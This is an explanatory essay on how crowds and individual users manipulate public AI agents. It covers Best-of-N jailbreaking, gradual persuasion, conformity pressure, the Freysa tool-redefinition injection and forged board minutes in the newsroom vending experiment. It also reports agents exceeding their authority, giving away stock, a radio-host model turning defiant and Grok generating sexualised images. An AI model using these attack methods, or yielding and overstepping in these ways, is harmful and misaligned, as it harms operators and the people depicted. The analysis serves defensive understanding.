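Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X about its own existence, along with jokes and shock humour. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, released it in 2024. According to the reporter Burt Helm, it had only a few dozen followers at first. Then the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began to follow it, joke with it and flatter it.

Truth Terminal told Andreessen about a plan to launch a cryptocurrency token, which only people who had interacted enough with the agent could buy. Andreessen called the terms "acceptable", asked for a wallet address and sent about $50,000 in bitcoin, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the gift to 9 July 2024.

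A few months later an anonymous developer created a token called GOAT, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. The token's total market value reached about $300 million that October. AMBCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Truth Terminal owned about $300,000 worth of it. If that is right, an agent with a large public following was promoting a token whose price affected the value of its own wallet.

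Andreessen's bitcoin grant doesn't seem to have given the bot the idea of launching a token. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, write that the grant "sparked" that ambition, but in the International Business Times account the bot had announced the plan before Andreessen paid. The money may have made the plan more credible, and it certainly attracted attention.

The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* also reports that users began "farming" interactions with the bot once it had mentioned a token. They had a financial reason to do so, since talking to the bot might later entitle them to buy the token. An agent that reads its replies would then have received a lot of text from people who wanted something from it.

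The meaning of "interests" is less clear here. Zhou and Ackerman's results give no reason to think that a model writes differently because a wallet's balance has gone up. The model has no access to the balance unless someone puts it in the context, though a person who controls the wallet knows it. Ayrey said Truth Terminal wrote its own posts but that he filtered them before they appeared, and Protos reports that he described it as only semi-autonomous. A gift to an agent like this can therefore create a conflict of interest for the humans who run it, even if the gift doesn't affect the model.

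### Two fundraisers at the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, work towards a shared goal while people watch online. In 2025 the organisers told four agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. The agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days, in a chat room open to viewers. Tekofsky describes what followed in *Season 1 Recap*.

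The agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives children vitamin A supplements, and later added the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. The agents raised a total of $1,984, with $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

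Viewers distracted the agents from the start. AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* records that OpenAI's o1 agreed to play Wordle on the first day. Other viewers got an agent to build an arcade game, watch cat videos, write maths exercises in Spanish or plan a trip to Warsaw. Claude 3.5 Sonnet briefly looked into the connection between effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing good efficiently, and the video game company EA Sports. Someone inspired the agents to try making a page on OnlyFans, a site known for adult content. The organisers introduced chat moderation earlier than they had planned.

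The accounts include no mention of payment for any of these diversions. The agents seem to have been so willing to help whoever spoke to them that nobody needed to offer money. Other viewers were helpful. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors by email and made up an address, a human had to point out that it didn't exist.

For the following year's fundraiser, the organisers used newer models, aimed for a similar number of hours and closed the chat to people. The agents, now raising money for Doctors Without Borders, made a 29-page campaign site, two games and a promotional video, and collected $510.

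| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Contact with strangers | Viewers in the chat, Twitter, press release | Unsolicited messages to people needed approval |
| Promotion | Mainly to people | Mostly to other AI agents |

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks donations fell mainly because the human audience was smaller and less excited. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. She partly blames the closed chat, since viewers could no longer tease or help the agents. The novelty had also faded, because by 2026 many people were using AI agents at work and a fundraiser run by agents was no longer the first of its kind.

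The agents' own choices probably didn't help. They had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village, and they then aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

Rules and errors also slowed the agents down. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, the agent gemini-3-1-pro mentions a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to humans. The organisers added a tool for requesting exceptions, but a fault lost every request made on the tool's first day, and approvals were slow after that. For weeks the agents also mistakenly believed that the previous year's total was $232, and they celebrated beating it. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a summary written by a language model, reports that an organiser corrected them when they had raised $300.

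The two years differed in too many ways to tell how much of the $1,474 shortfall came from closing the chat. Tekofsky calls the Village a field experiment that can't isolate causes. It still shows why an operator might hesitate to shut the audience out, since the people who wasted the agents' time in 2025 belonged to the same crowd that gave the money.

Closing the chat didn't end human influence either. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, reported broken links, suggested making a game and objected that an automatic thank-you letter was misleading. According to AI Digest, the agents acted on the criticism each time. The advice was good and improved the campaign, but one attentive stranger was shaping much of what the agents did, and a less friendly one might have had the same access.

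### Why a fundraising goal gives donors leverage

Verbal offers of money had little effect in the experiments, but those models had no use for the money. An agent instructed to raise as much as possible does have a use for it, and agreeing to a donor's request moves the agent towards its goal. A conditional donation is therefore more like the built-in incentives in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* than like a tip.

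Suppose a viewer offers the charity stream $100 if the host will mock a rival charity. Refusing would lose $100, but the harm from agreeing is harder to measure because it includes damage to the charity's reputation, the rival's feelings and the trust of viewers who never say anything. If the operator's instructions mention only the total raised, that harm may have little effect on the model's reply. The donor then doesn't have to forge an instruction or get round a filter, because the operator has already given the host a reason to agree.

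Small campaigns are especially vulnerable to pressure from donations that come with requests. The 17 donors in 2026 gave an average of $30 each, so a single $100 offer would have equaled about a fifth of everything the agents raised. A campaign with thousands of donors could turn down the same offer with little effect on its total.

The accounts of the AI Village describe no donor who used this leverage to get something improper. The closest case was on the last day of the 2025 fundraiser, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it had emailed a viewer about an offer of 1 SOL, a unit of cryptocurrency, for the Malaria Consortium. AI Digest mentions no conditions, and the offer may have been a simple gift. Still, the agent was spending its time on individual offers with less than three hours left and several of its usual tools unavailable.

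In 2026, the agents also wrote a poem that would unlock once donations reached $500. They chose the act and the price before anyone paid, and every donor contributed to the same result. A donor who proposes a bargain chooses the act, the price and the timing. If the charity stream is $40 short of its target with ten minutes left, a viewer offering $40 can ask for much more than that amount would usually get.

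## Why does repeating a request work?

Suppose a viewer of the charity stream keeps asking the host to insult a rival charity, and the host declines at first but eventually does it. There are three possible reasons. The model's replies are partly random, so a later try may have come out differently. The earlier exchange may have made the host more likely to agree, because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far. Or, if the agent has been running for weeks, repeated text may have built up in its context or memory until it shapes everything the agent says.

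### Fresh draws

The software that runs a model usually picks each token at random, favouring the more likely ones. The model can therefore refuse a request and then comply when someone repeats it.

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if p is 0.5%, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

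If each try costs c and works with probability p, an attacker who keeps going until one works spends c/p on average. The attacker always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p it fails, leaving the same average number of tries, E, still to go. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. At $5 a try and a 0.5% chance of success, that is 200 tries and $1,000. Actual spending varies widely around this average. Half of all attackers would succeed within 139 tries, for $695 or less, while 37% would still have failed after spending $1,000.

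An ordinary chat message costs nothing but time, so even a tiny p may be enough for a patient viewer.

### Best-of-N

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used this kind of repetition against the leading models of the time. For each of 159 harmful requests, their program sent up to 10,000 versions with randomly scrambled letters and changed capitals, stopping when the model gave a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text, 41% within 100 tries, and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 89% within 10,000 tries. Running the attack on GPT-4o with 100 tries cost $9 and worked on half the requests.

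Over 500 tries, scrambled requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same requests sent unchanged, depending on the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a very small open model, where resending the same text helped less than trying new wordings.

Operators can't stop repeated requests from working by turning off the randomness in a model's output. When Hughes and colleagues set it to its minimum, the attacks' success rate fell by less than one percentage point on one model and by 28 points on the model with the largest drop. Each scrambled version of a request was a new input, so it could still get a different answer. A text that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time, but those are still far better odds than someone starting from scratch would have.

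Those models are now old, and newer tests of the method have mostly used small or cheap models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. Within 1,000 tries, the method worked on 89% or 93% of the requests, depending on which of two automatic judges scored the answers.

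### Why the formula can promise too much

An attacker rarely knows p for the agent they are targeting. At best they know an average, and using an average in the formula makes repetition look more effective than it is.

Suppose hosts like the charity's give in to 0.5% of tries on average, but only because one host in ten gives in to 5% of tries and the other nine never do. Two hundred tries against a host picked at random then succeed about 10% of the time, rather than 63%, because they all go to the same host and tend to fail together. After 50 failures, the chance that the host is a weak one has dropped from 10% to under 1%, so a sensible attacker moves on. An attacker who refused to give up would spend money forever in nine cases out of ten, so the c/p estimate fails too.

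The same thing happens whenever p varies between agents or requests but stays the same from one try to the next. The formula's failure chance, (1 − p)^n, curves upwards when plotted against p, so its average over different values of p is higher than its value at the average p (Jensen's inequality).

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, such as emailing a login code to a stranger. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single try and 80% of the time over 25 tries. With p at 57%, the formula puts the chance of 25 straight failures at less than one in a billion, far below the observed 20%. The tasks differed widely in difficulty, and repetition helped much less with the hard ones.

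Feng and colleagues instead describe the spread of p across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve set by two numbers, α and β. Averaging the chance of N straight failures over that curve gives the share of requests that fail on all N tries, which for large N is roughly Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α). Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With a single fixed p, doubling the number of tries squares the chance of failure, so 37% becomes 13%. With the Beta distribution and an α of 0.4, doubling the tries removes only about a quarter of the remaining failures.

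Estimating p separately for each request has the opposite problem. If a request fails 100 times out of 100, its estimated p is zero, and the formula then predicts that it will never succeed, however often it is repeated. Feng and colleagues found that this method missed the true success rate at 1,000 tries by 12 percentage points on average, nearly always by underestimating it. Their own method missed by 1.7 points.

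Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the exact shape of the curve. Feng and colleagues treat the exponent as fixed, but in Biroli's tests on five open models it drifted as the number of tries grew. Operators therefore may not be able to rely on a test of 100 tries to predict what happens after 10,000.

Operators should be wary of single-try results. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences on one small model. The first stopped 99.8% of individual tries and the second stopped 95.6%, but over 100 tries the first failed on 12 of 100 forbidden requests and the second on 10.

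### Attackers who learn

The formula also assumes that the 200th try is no more likely to succeed than the first, but people and programs can use the replies to improve their later tries.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started with prompt injections found on real websites and aimed them at agents that browse the web. When one failed, a model reviewed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 tries. The same table of results shows the formula failing in both directions:

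| Agent's model | First try | After up to 64 revised tries | What the formula predicts for 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |

Many attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 seem to have had no chance of working, however often the program revised them. Revising the attacks on GPT-5.5, however, exposed weaknesses that repeating them unchanged would probably have missed. An attacker on a livestream would learn more slowly than the program did, because the reviewing model had access to the agent's whole run, while a viewer sees only what the host says and does.

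Attackers can also learn from each other. In a public chat, every viewer can see which earlier attempts nearly worked. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), teams of AI agents posted notes on a shared whiteboard as they searched for injections, and they succeeded against models that had resisted fixed attacks.

### Pressure within one conversation

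Each attempt discussed so far starts a new conversation. In a continuing conversation, the model's input also includes its own earlier replies. If those replies show it agreeing to a small request, it may be more likely to agree to a slightly larger one.

Psychologists call the human version "foot in the door". *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) describes a 1966 experiment by Freedman and Fraser in which people who had put up a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to accept a large, obtrusive one later.

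*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o mini was more likely to comply with a request after agreeing to a smaller one. It also tested six other principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the researchers. Across 28,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance with requests the model was meant to refuse from 33% to 72%. Starting with a smaller request had the strongest effect. The model complied 19% of the time when asked directly for a particular insult, and every time when the researchers asked for a milder insult first.

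GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, and an insult the user has asked for does little harm. The 2026 follow-up by Meincke and colleagues tested drug-making requests on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. Across 126,000 conversations, the seven principles raised average compliance from 35% to 51%. Getting the model to first explain how to make a related substance raised compliance from 47% to 83%. The models sometimes recognized the tactics, and one noted in its reasoning that the user was trying to flatter it.

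The newer models resisted better overall, but the small first step still worked well. The reason is less certain. The researchers suggest that models learn from human writing, in which people tend to follow through on what they have started, and that training on human feedback then rewards agreeable replies. In their published example, however, the comparison conversation contained only the final request, while the other already included an answer about similar chemistry. A simpler explanation may be that this answer served as a template, whether or not the model also tended to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

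An audience might ask the charity's host to praise its own charity, then compare it with a rival, then joke about the rival, and then mock the rival. Each request is only a little worse than the one before, so a filter that checks one message at a time may not flag any of them.

None of these experiments tested the simplest form of pressure, repeating a request after a refusal. The refusal stays in the context too, and it could make the model more or less likely to comply. In Jordan's door-in-the-face test, an earlier refusal made Claude Opus 5 more willing to grant a smaller request and Gemini 3.1 Pro much less willing. An attacker facing a model like Gemini would do better to start a new conversation, without the refusal. An operator whose program drops old messages to save money may give the attacker the same advantage by removing the refusal from the context.

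### Text that builds up

A livestream host or social media agent may run for months, and its program feeds some of its past output back to it, either directly or through stored notes. Over time, repetition can change how the agent behaves, even if no single message has much effect.

The clearest example, which involved no attacker, comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that gave four AI models a radio station each. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, each model got the same starting prompt, $20, and control over the music, programmes, money and contact with listeners.

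Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began as the best presenter of the four. It later settled on the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest", and its use of the phrase rose from 80 to 229 times a day. The phrase appeared in 99% of broadcasts for 84 days in a row. Grok repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days. The likely cause is feedback. Once a phrase has appeared many times in the text the model reads, the model is more likely to repeat it, and each repetition adds another copy to that text.

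The station run by Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in a different way. The model took up the cause of a person shot by US immigration officers, became interested in strikes and working conditions, and tried to quit. Andon Labs sent automated messages of encouragement to keep it on air. The company says the model treated these messages as coming from an authority figure and became defiant. In a long broadcast on 4 March, it told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing".

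These messages were meant to be friendly, but they seem to have pushed the model away from what the sender wanted. An operator who automatically sends a reminder whenever the host drifts should check that the reminders aren't making the drift worse.

Each model had only one station, so chance may explain some of the differences. Build-up isn't inevitable. The GPT station stayed calm and varied throughout, and the Claude station became more stable after it switched to Opus 4.7 in April.

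Still, a viewer could set off the same kind of loop on purpose. If a viewer keeps posting a slogan and the host keeps repeating it in replies, the slogan enters the context twice each time, once in the chat message and once in the host's reply. If the program then saves a summary of the stream, the slogan may come back the next day, after the viewer has left. Limiting how often the viewer can post would slow this down, but it wouldn't remove the copies the host has already made.

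### What caps and prices do

Limits and fees work best against fresh draws, where the number of tries matters most. Their effect depends on what success is worth to the attacker. If each try succeeds with probability p and success is worth V, one more try is worth pV on average, so a rational attacker stops when the fee rises above pV. For example, if p is 0.5% and the wallet holds $10,000, the attacker stops when a try costs more than $50.

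The table shows what such an attacker would do under five rules, assuming that p is known and the attacker doesn't learn.

| Rule | Tries allowed or worth making | Chance of success | Average spend | Spend per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 a try, no limit | As many as it takes | Near 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $5 a try, at most 200 | 200 | 63% | $633 | $1,000 |
| $5 a try, at most 20 | 20 | 10% | $95 | $1,000 |
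| Starts at $5, rises 1% a try | 232 | 69% | $2,166 | $3,151 |
| Starts at $5, rises 10% a try | 25 | 12% | $453 | $3,845 |

A cap on repeated requests makes an attacker less likely to succeed, but the attacker also makes fewer requests, so the average number of requests per success stays the same. The cap helps only if attackers can't get round it, for example by opening more accounts.

Raising the price with each try makes each success cost more, but a slow rise hardly protects a valuable target. If the price rises 1% per try, the attacker can still afford 232 tries and will probably succeed. A 10% rise stops most attackers early, but honest donors also pay more. A viewer who pays for five songs would pay $7.32 for the fifth.

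If an attacker keeps trying until they win, even a small price increase per try can make their average spend infinite. This happens when the price grows with each try by more than about p, the chance that a single try succeeds, because long runs of failure become expensive faster than they become unlikely. If p is 0.5%, a 1% increase per try is enough.

These calculations work less well for attackers who want a laugh or revenge, because nobody can put a value on what they gain. On a charity stream, the attacker's $1,000 goes to the charity unless the attacker later disputes the payments.

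### Freysa

On 22 November 2024, the organisers of a game released Freysa, an AI agent guarding a pool of cryptocurrency, and invited the public to persuade it to hand the money over. Players had to pay for each attempt. Freysa had one tool for approving a transfer and another for rejecting one. Under its standing instructions, deciding to send the money would count as failure, regardless of what anyone said, and this rule could never change.

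Players paid in ether, a cryptocurrency, for every message. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10 and the price rose 0.78% with each message, up to $4,500. The organisers put 70% of the fees into the prize. The system prompt and source code were public, so players could study Freysa's tools before they paid.

The first 481 messages failed. One player posed as a security auditor, and another argued that approving the transfer would build trust between humans and machines.

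The 482nd message, from a player called p0pular.eth, combined several tricks. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, found what he thinks is the full text in the site's code. The player first imitated the start of a new technical session, then told the model to reply only with a tool call, with no apologies, explanations or refusals. Next, the player restated Freysa's main duty, protecting the money, and redefined the tools, claiming that the approval tool was for money coming in and the rejection tool was for money going out. Finally, the player offered to donate $100.

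If the model accepted the new definition, approving a donation was the obvious way to protect the treasury. Freysa called the approval tool, which sent the player the whole $47,316 pool. In the message, the player never asked Freysa to break its rule. The Decoder describes the $100 donation as fake, so the player seems not to have sent any money.

The last message cost $444.36, according to Willison. The Decoder wrote that fees eventually reached $4,500, but that was the maximum the rules allowed, and nobody paid it.

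The rising fee didn't protect the money, partly because some of each fee went into the prize pool. Each message raised the price of the next by 0.78%. If fees were the pool's only source, the price of a message would settle at about 1.1% of the prize (0.0078 divided by 0.7, the share of each fee added to the pool) and stay there until it reached the maximum. Sending a message would therefore be worthwhile for anyone who thought it had a better than 1.1% chance of winning. When the game ended, the price was 0.94% of the prize. The players also shared the cost of finding a message that worked. At the published rate, the 195 of them paid about $53,000 in fees between them, though only one message had to succeed.

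Freysa gave in once in 482 tries, but that 0.2% rate isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that any one try would work, because the tries were neither alike nor independent. The winning message was quite different from the failures and might have worked on the first day. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that all the earlier players' messages also influenced the model, which could have helped the winner or made the job harder.

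Two more rounds followed, and players won both. The organisers cut the maximum fee to $20 for the first of them, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The prize reached $12,920, so by the end a message was worth sending even if it had only a 0.15% chance of working.

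## What changes when many people push together?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on 23 March 2016. People could talk to it on Twitter and two messaging apps, and it picked up new language from them. CNN (2016) reported that users quickly discovered Tay would post whatever they said if they told it to "repeat after me". Others got it to agree with hateful statements. Tay was soon praising Hitler, and Microsoft shut it down 16 hours after launch, by which time it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

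People barely needed to coordinate to manipulate Tay, although Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack". The trick took three words and worked in public, so anyone who saw it could copy it. It is still unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learnt and how much it was only repeating. The models behind current agents generally don't learn from each conversation as Tay did, so a crowd has to influence them through the context and any stored notes.

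### What numbers add

Two hundred people can try a wider range of ideas than one person, and they can do it at once. One person's attempts tend to resemble each other and fail for the same reason, which is partly why the formula for repeated attempts can overestimate the chance of success. If the chat is public, only one member of the crowd has to find each weakness, because the rest can copy the successful attempt within seconds.

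A false claim can also look true when many people repeat it. Suppose a viewer of the charity stream says that the host promised yesterday to insult a rival charity. The host has no record of this and may doubt one viewer. If thirty others say they remember the promise, the host's context contains thirty-one statements in favour and none against, even if the thirty are only repeating the first. Similarly, when thirty viewers demand a song, it can look as if all thousand viewers want it, though most have said nothing.

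A crowd can drown out other viewers without persuading the model of anything. If ordinary viewers send 60 messages a minute and fifty coordinated accounts each post every ten seconds, those accounts send 300 messages a minute. If a program passes a random sample of the chat to the model, about five-sixths of the sample will come from those accounts. When they falsely claim that the host made a promise, the model may never see a message from a viewer who corrects them.

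### An office full of customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop for the company's staff. Anthropic set up the project with Andon Labs, the start-up behind the radio stations. The first shop was a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in the San Francisco office. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat app.

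The staff immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to give instructions for making harmful substances, but it was much easier to persuade on price. Anthropic reported that people talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and that many others then used those discounts to lower their own quoted prices. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

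The cubes started as one employee's joke. Others joined in, and Claudius quoted prices for the metal without first checking its cost. The shop took its largest loss when it bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

Customers in this shop cited favours granted to others when asking for their own. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, a steady stream of requests from many people may have outweighed one sensible objection.

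### A manager for the shopkeeper

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, keep records on customers, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Anthropic considers this rule one of its most effective changes, although it led to higher quotes and longer waits. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

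Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set sales targets and decided on requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour approved these requests about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which, unlike discounts, cost the shop the full price of an item.

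Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The staff had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so the new tools and instructions may not be the only reason for the improvement.

The same audience sometimes protected the shop. Both agents were ready to lock in a price for a large onion delivery months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When Claudius offered another employee a job guarding the fridge at $10 an hour, a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum.

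### The newsroom coup

In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked it, described the result in an article that To Vima republished.

The first version of Claudius used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept strictly to its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it. Stern then opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, sent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It eventually declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", with everything free for a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He told Claudius it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero.

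The journalists also talked it into buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". It ordered a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave everything away. By then its losses had passed $1,000.

After a week, Anthropic replaced it with a version running on Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour in charge. Seymour ended the giveaway, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special orders. Long then produced a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also forged notes of a board meeting, naming people in the Slack channel as directors. The notes said the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, the two discussed it, and Seymour accepted it, which made everything free again.

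Long and Barry each worked mostly alone, so neither giveaway required pressure from a crowd. The larger audience mainly meant that more people were looking for weaknesses, and two of them succeeded. The forged notes also worked partly by inventing a group, presenting one reporter's wish as the decision of a board of real people. Seymour was a poor check because it got its information about the decision from the agent it was supposed to supervise. A list of directors that neither agent could edit would have exposed the forgery.

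Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested another possible cause, that the model lost track of its goals as instructions and conversations filled its context. A busy channel fills the context faster, even if everyone in it is honest. The model also had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic offers the public, so an ordinary Claude agent might have done better.

### Do models follow a majority?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Subjects went along with the actors about a third of the time. Researchers now run similar tests on language models. The model answers a question alone, then again after reading that others chose a different answer.

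Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. For the questions each model had answered correctly, they measured how often it switched to the wrong answer its supposed peers gave.

| What the model read | General knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
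| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, stated plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, sounding certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers, giving a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the switched answers had been lucky guesses, but models also switched answers they had kept when one peer disagreed. Four disagreeing peers changed 14.7% of these answers in general knowledge and 34.4% in hard science. Models switched most often when they couldn't check the answer. A host has the same problem when viewers tell it what it promised yesterday.

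These were mid-sized models, but the strongest commercial ones conform too. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) gave six of them, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, ten sentences with a missing word. Each model filled each blank 100 times. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and again after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

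When the model had often used both words itself, one participant made it choose the less favoured word 22 percentage points more often, and ten participants raised that to 49 points. Nearly all of the rise from 22 to 49 came with the first five participants. Claude Opus 5.5 shifted by 33 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 73. But when the participants chose a word with a very different meaning, the models' choices hardly changed, however many participants there were.

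A crowd may therefore find it easy to sway a host that is choosing between two songs, but hard to push it straight to something it would never consider. This is only a rough guide, because choosing a word is much less serious than breaking a rule. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suspect that an attacker could get further through a series of small, plausible steps, each with a few supporters.

How often a model follows others also depends on who they appear to be. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models wrong answers from seven others, and the models followed them 13.3% of the time. Describing the seven as members of the model's own group raised the rate to 16.7%, and describing them as outsiders lowered it to 7.6%. Even an arbitrary division into "blue" and "green" had an effect. When the outsiders were human, though, the rate was 11.8%, not clearly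 different from 13.3%, so an agent may not discount a human audience in the same way. Asking the models to reason before answering cut the 13.3% rate to 6.7%.

An operator might respond by telling the agent to distrust majorities. Hussain and Nielbo tested five such instructions and found that they made models more stubborn without making them more discerning. The best instruction from earlier research helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct general-knowledge answers, but it also made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction when the peers were right. A host with that instruction might ignore thirty viewers who truthfully say its sound has failed.

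Reasoning before answering was the exception, since it improved both figures on subjects where the models could work out the answer. It did not improve both on factual recall, where there is little to work out. The host needs a record of yesterday's stream to check a claim about a promise made then.

### One person with many accounts

Real crowds and fake ones call for different responses. If three hundred viewers ask the host to change the subject, the operator probably wants the host to listen, but if one person is running all three hundred accounts, the request should count only once. Some cases fall in between, such as when a popular streamer sends real followers to another channel with a slogan to repeat.

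The model can rarely tell these apart, because it usually receives only messages and display names. Similar wording is weak evidence, because real fans copy each other's jokes and one person can have a language model write three hundred different messages. Cyrek and Popiolek had the same trouble with nearly identical donations under different names. The platform may hold better evidence, such as account creation dates, but the model sees it only if the operator's program passes it on.

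*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) found that a repeated wrong answer may sway models even when it isn't attributed to separate people. The study tested six small open models on questions they had first answered correctly. A request to double-check changed 10.3% of the answers to wrong ones. Six lines stating the same wrong answer, with no speaker named, changed 66.5%. Attributing the lines to six numbered people changed 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors changed 79.4%.

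In a further test on two of the models, six named speakers misled them 62.7% of the time, the same line repeated six times did so 74.7% of the time, and a single unattributed line did so 91.6% of the time. The models seem to have treated the text as evidence whether or not it came from independent sources. Larger models might be more sensitive to the number of sources, but these results suggest that someone trying to mislead a small model gains little from inventing multiple speakers. Extra accounts would still help that person get around the operator's per-account limits.

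### Supervisors that read the same crowd

Some operators ask several models to judge whether a message is safe and then follow the majority. This works well if the models make different mistakes. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) examines what happens when every model first reads the same false opinion.

The panel had six open models and flagged an item if at least four called it unsafe. When six imaginary peers abstained, the panel wrongly flagged 43% of harmless items. When the peers called those items unsafe, the panel flagged every one, including a question about how to gut a fish. The average member's error rate rose from 56.5% to 87.5%. At that higher rate, at least four of six judges would be wrong together about 97% of the time, even if they erred independently.

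Panel members adopted 75% of suggestions that something was unsafe, but only 17% of suggestions that it was safe. The panel missed 6.3% of harmful items when the peers abstained and 7.7% when the peers called those items safe. If larger models behave similarly, a crowd that can address such a panel would find it easier to get an innocent viewer's messages blocked than to get abuse through. The operator can avoid much of this by showing each judge the message without the surrounding chat, although some messages make sense only in context.

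Seymour was in a similar position to a panel member. It used the same model as Claudius and, when the forged board papers arrived, relied on the same false information.

### Grok and the edited photographs

Sometimes a crowd can misuse an agent without tricking it. Grok has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter pictures. According to Newswav, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photographs of real people. Interest rose sharply two days later, after Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

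In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. Using AI classifiers and some manual checks, they estimated that at least 1.8 million showed sexualised women.
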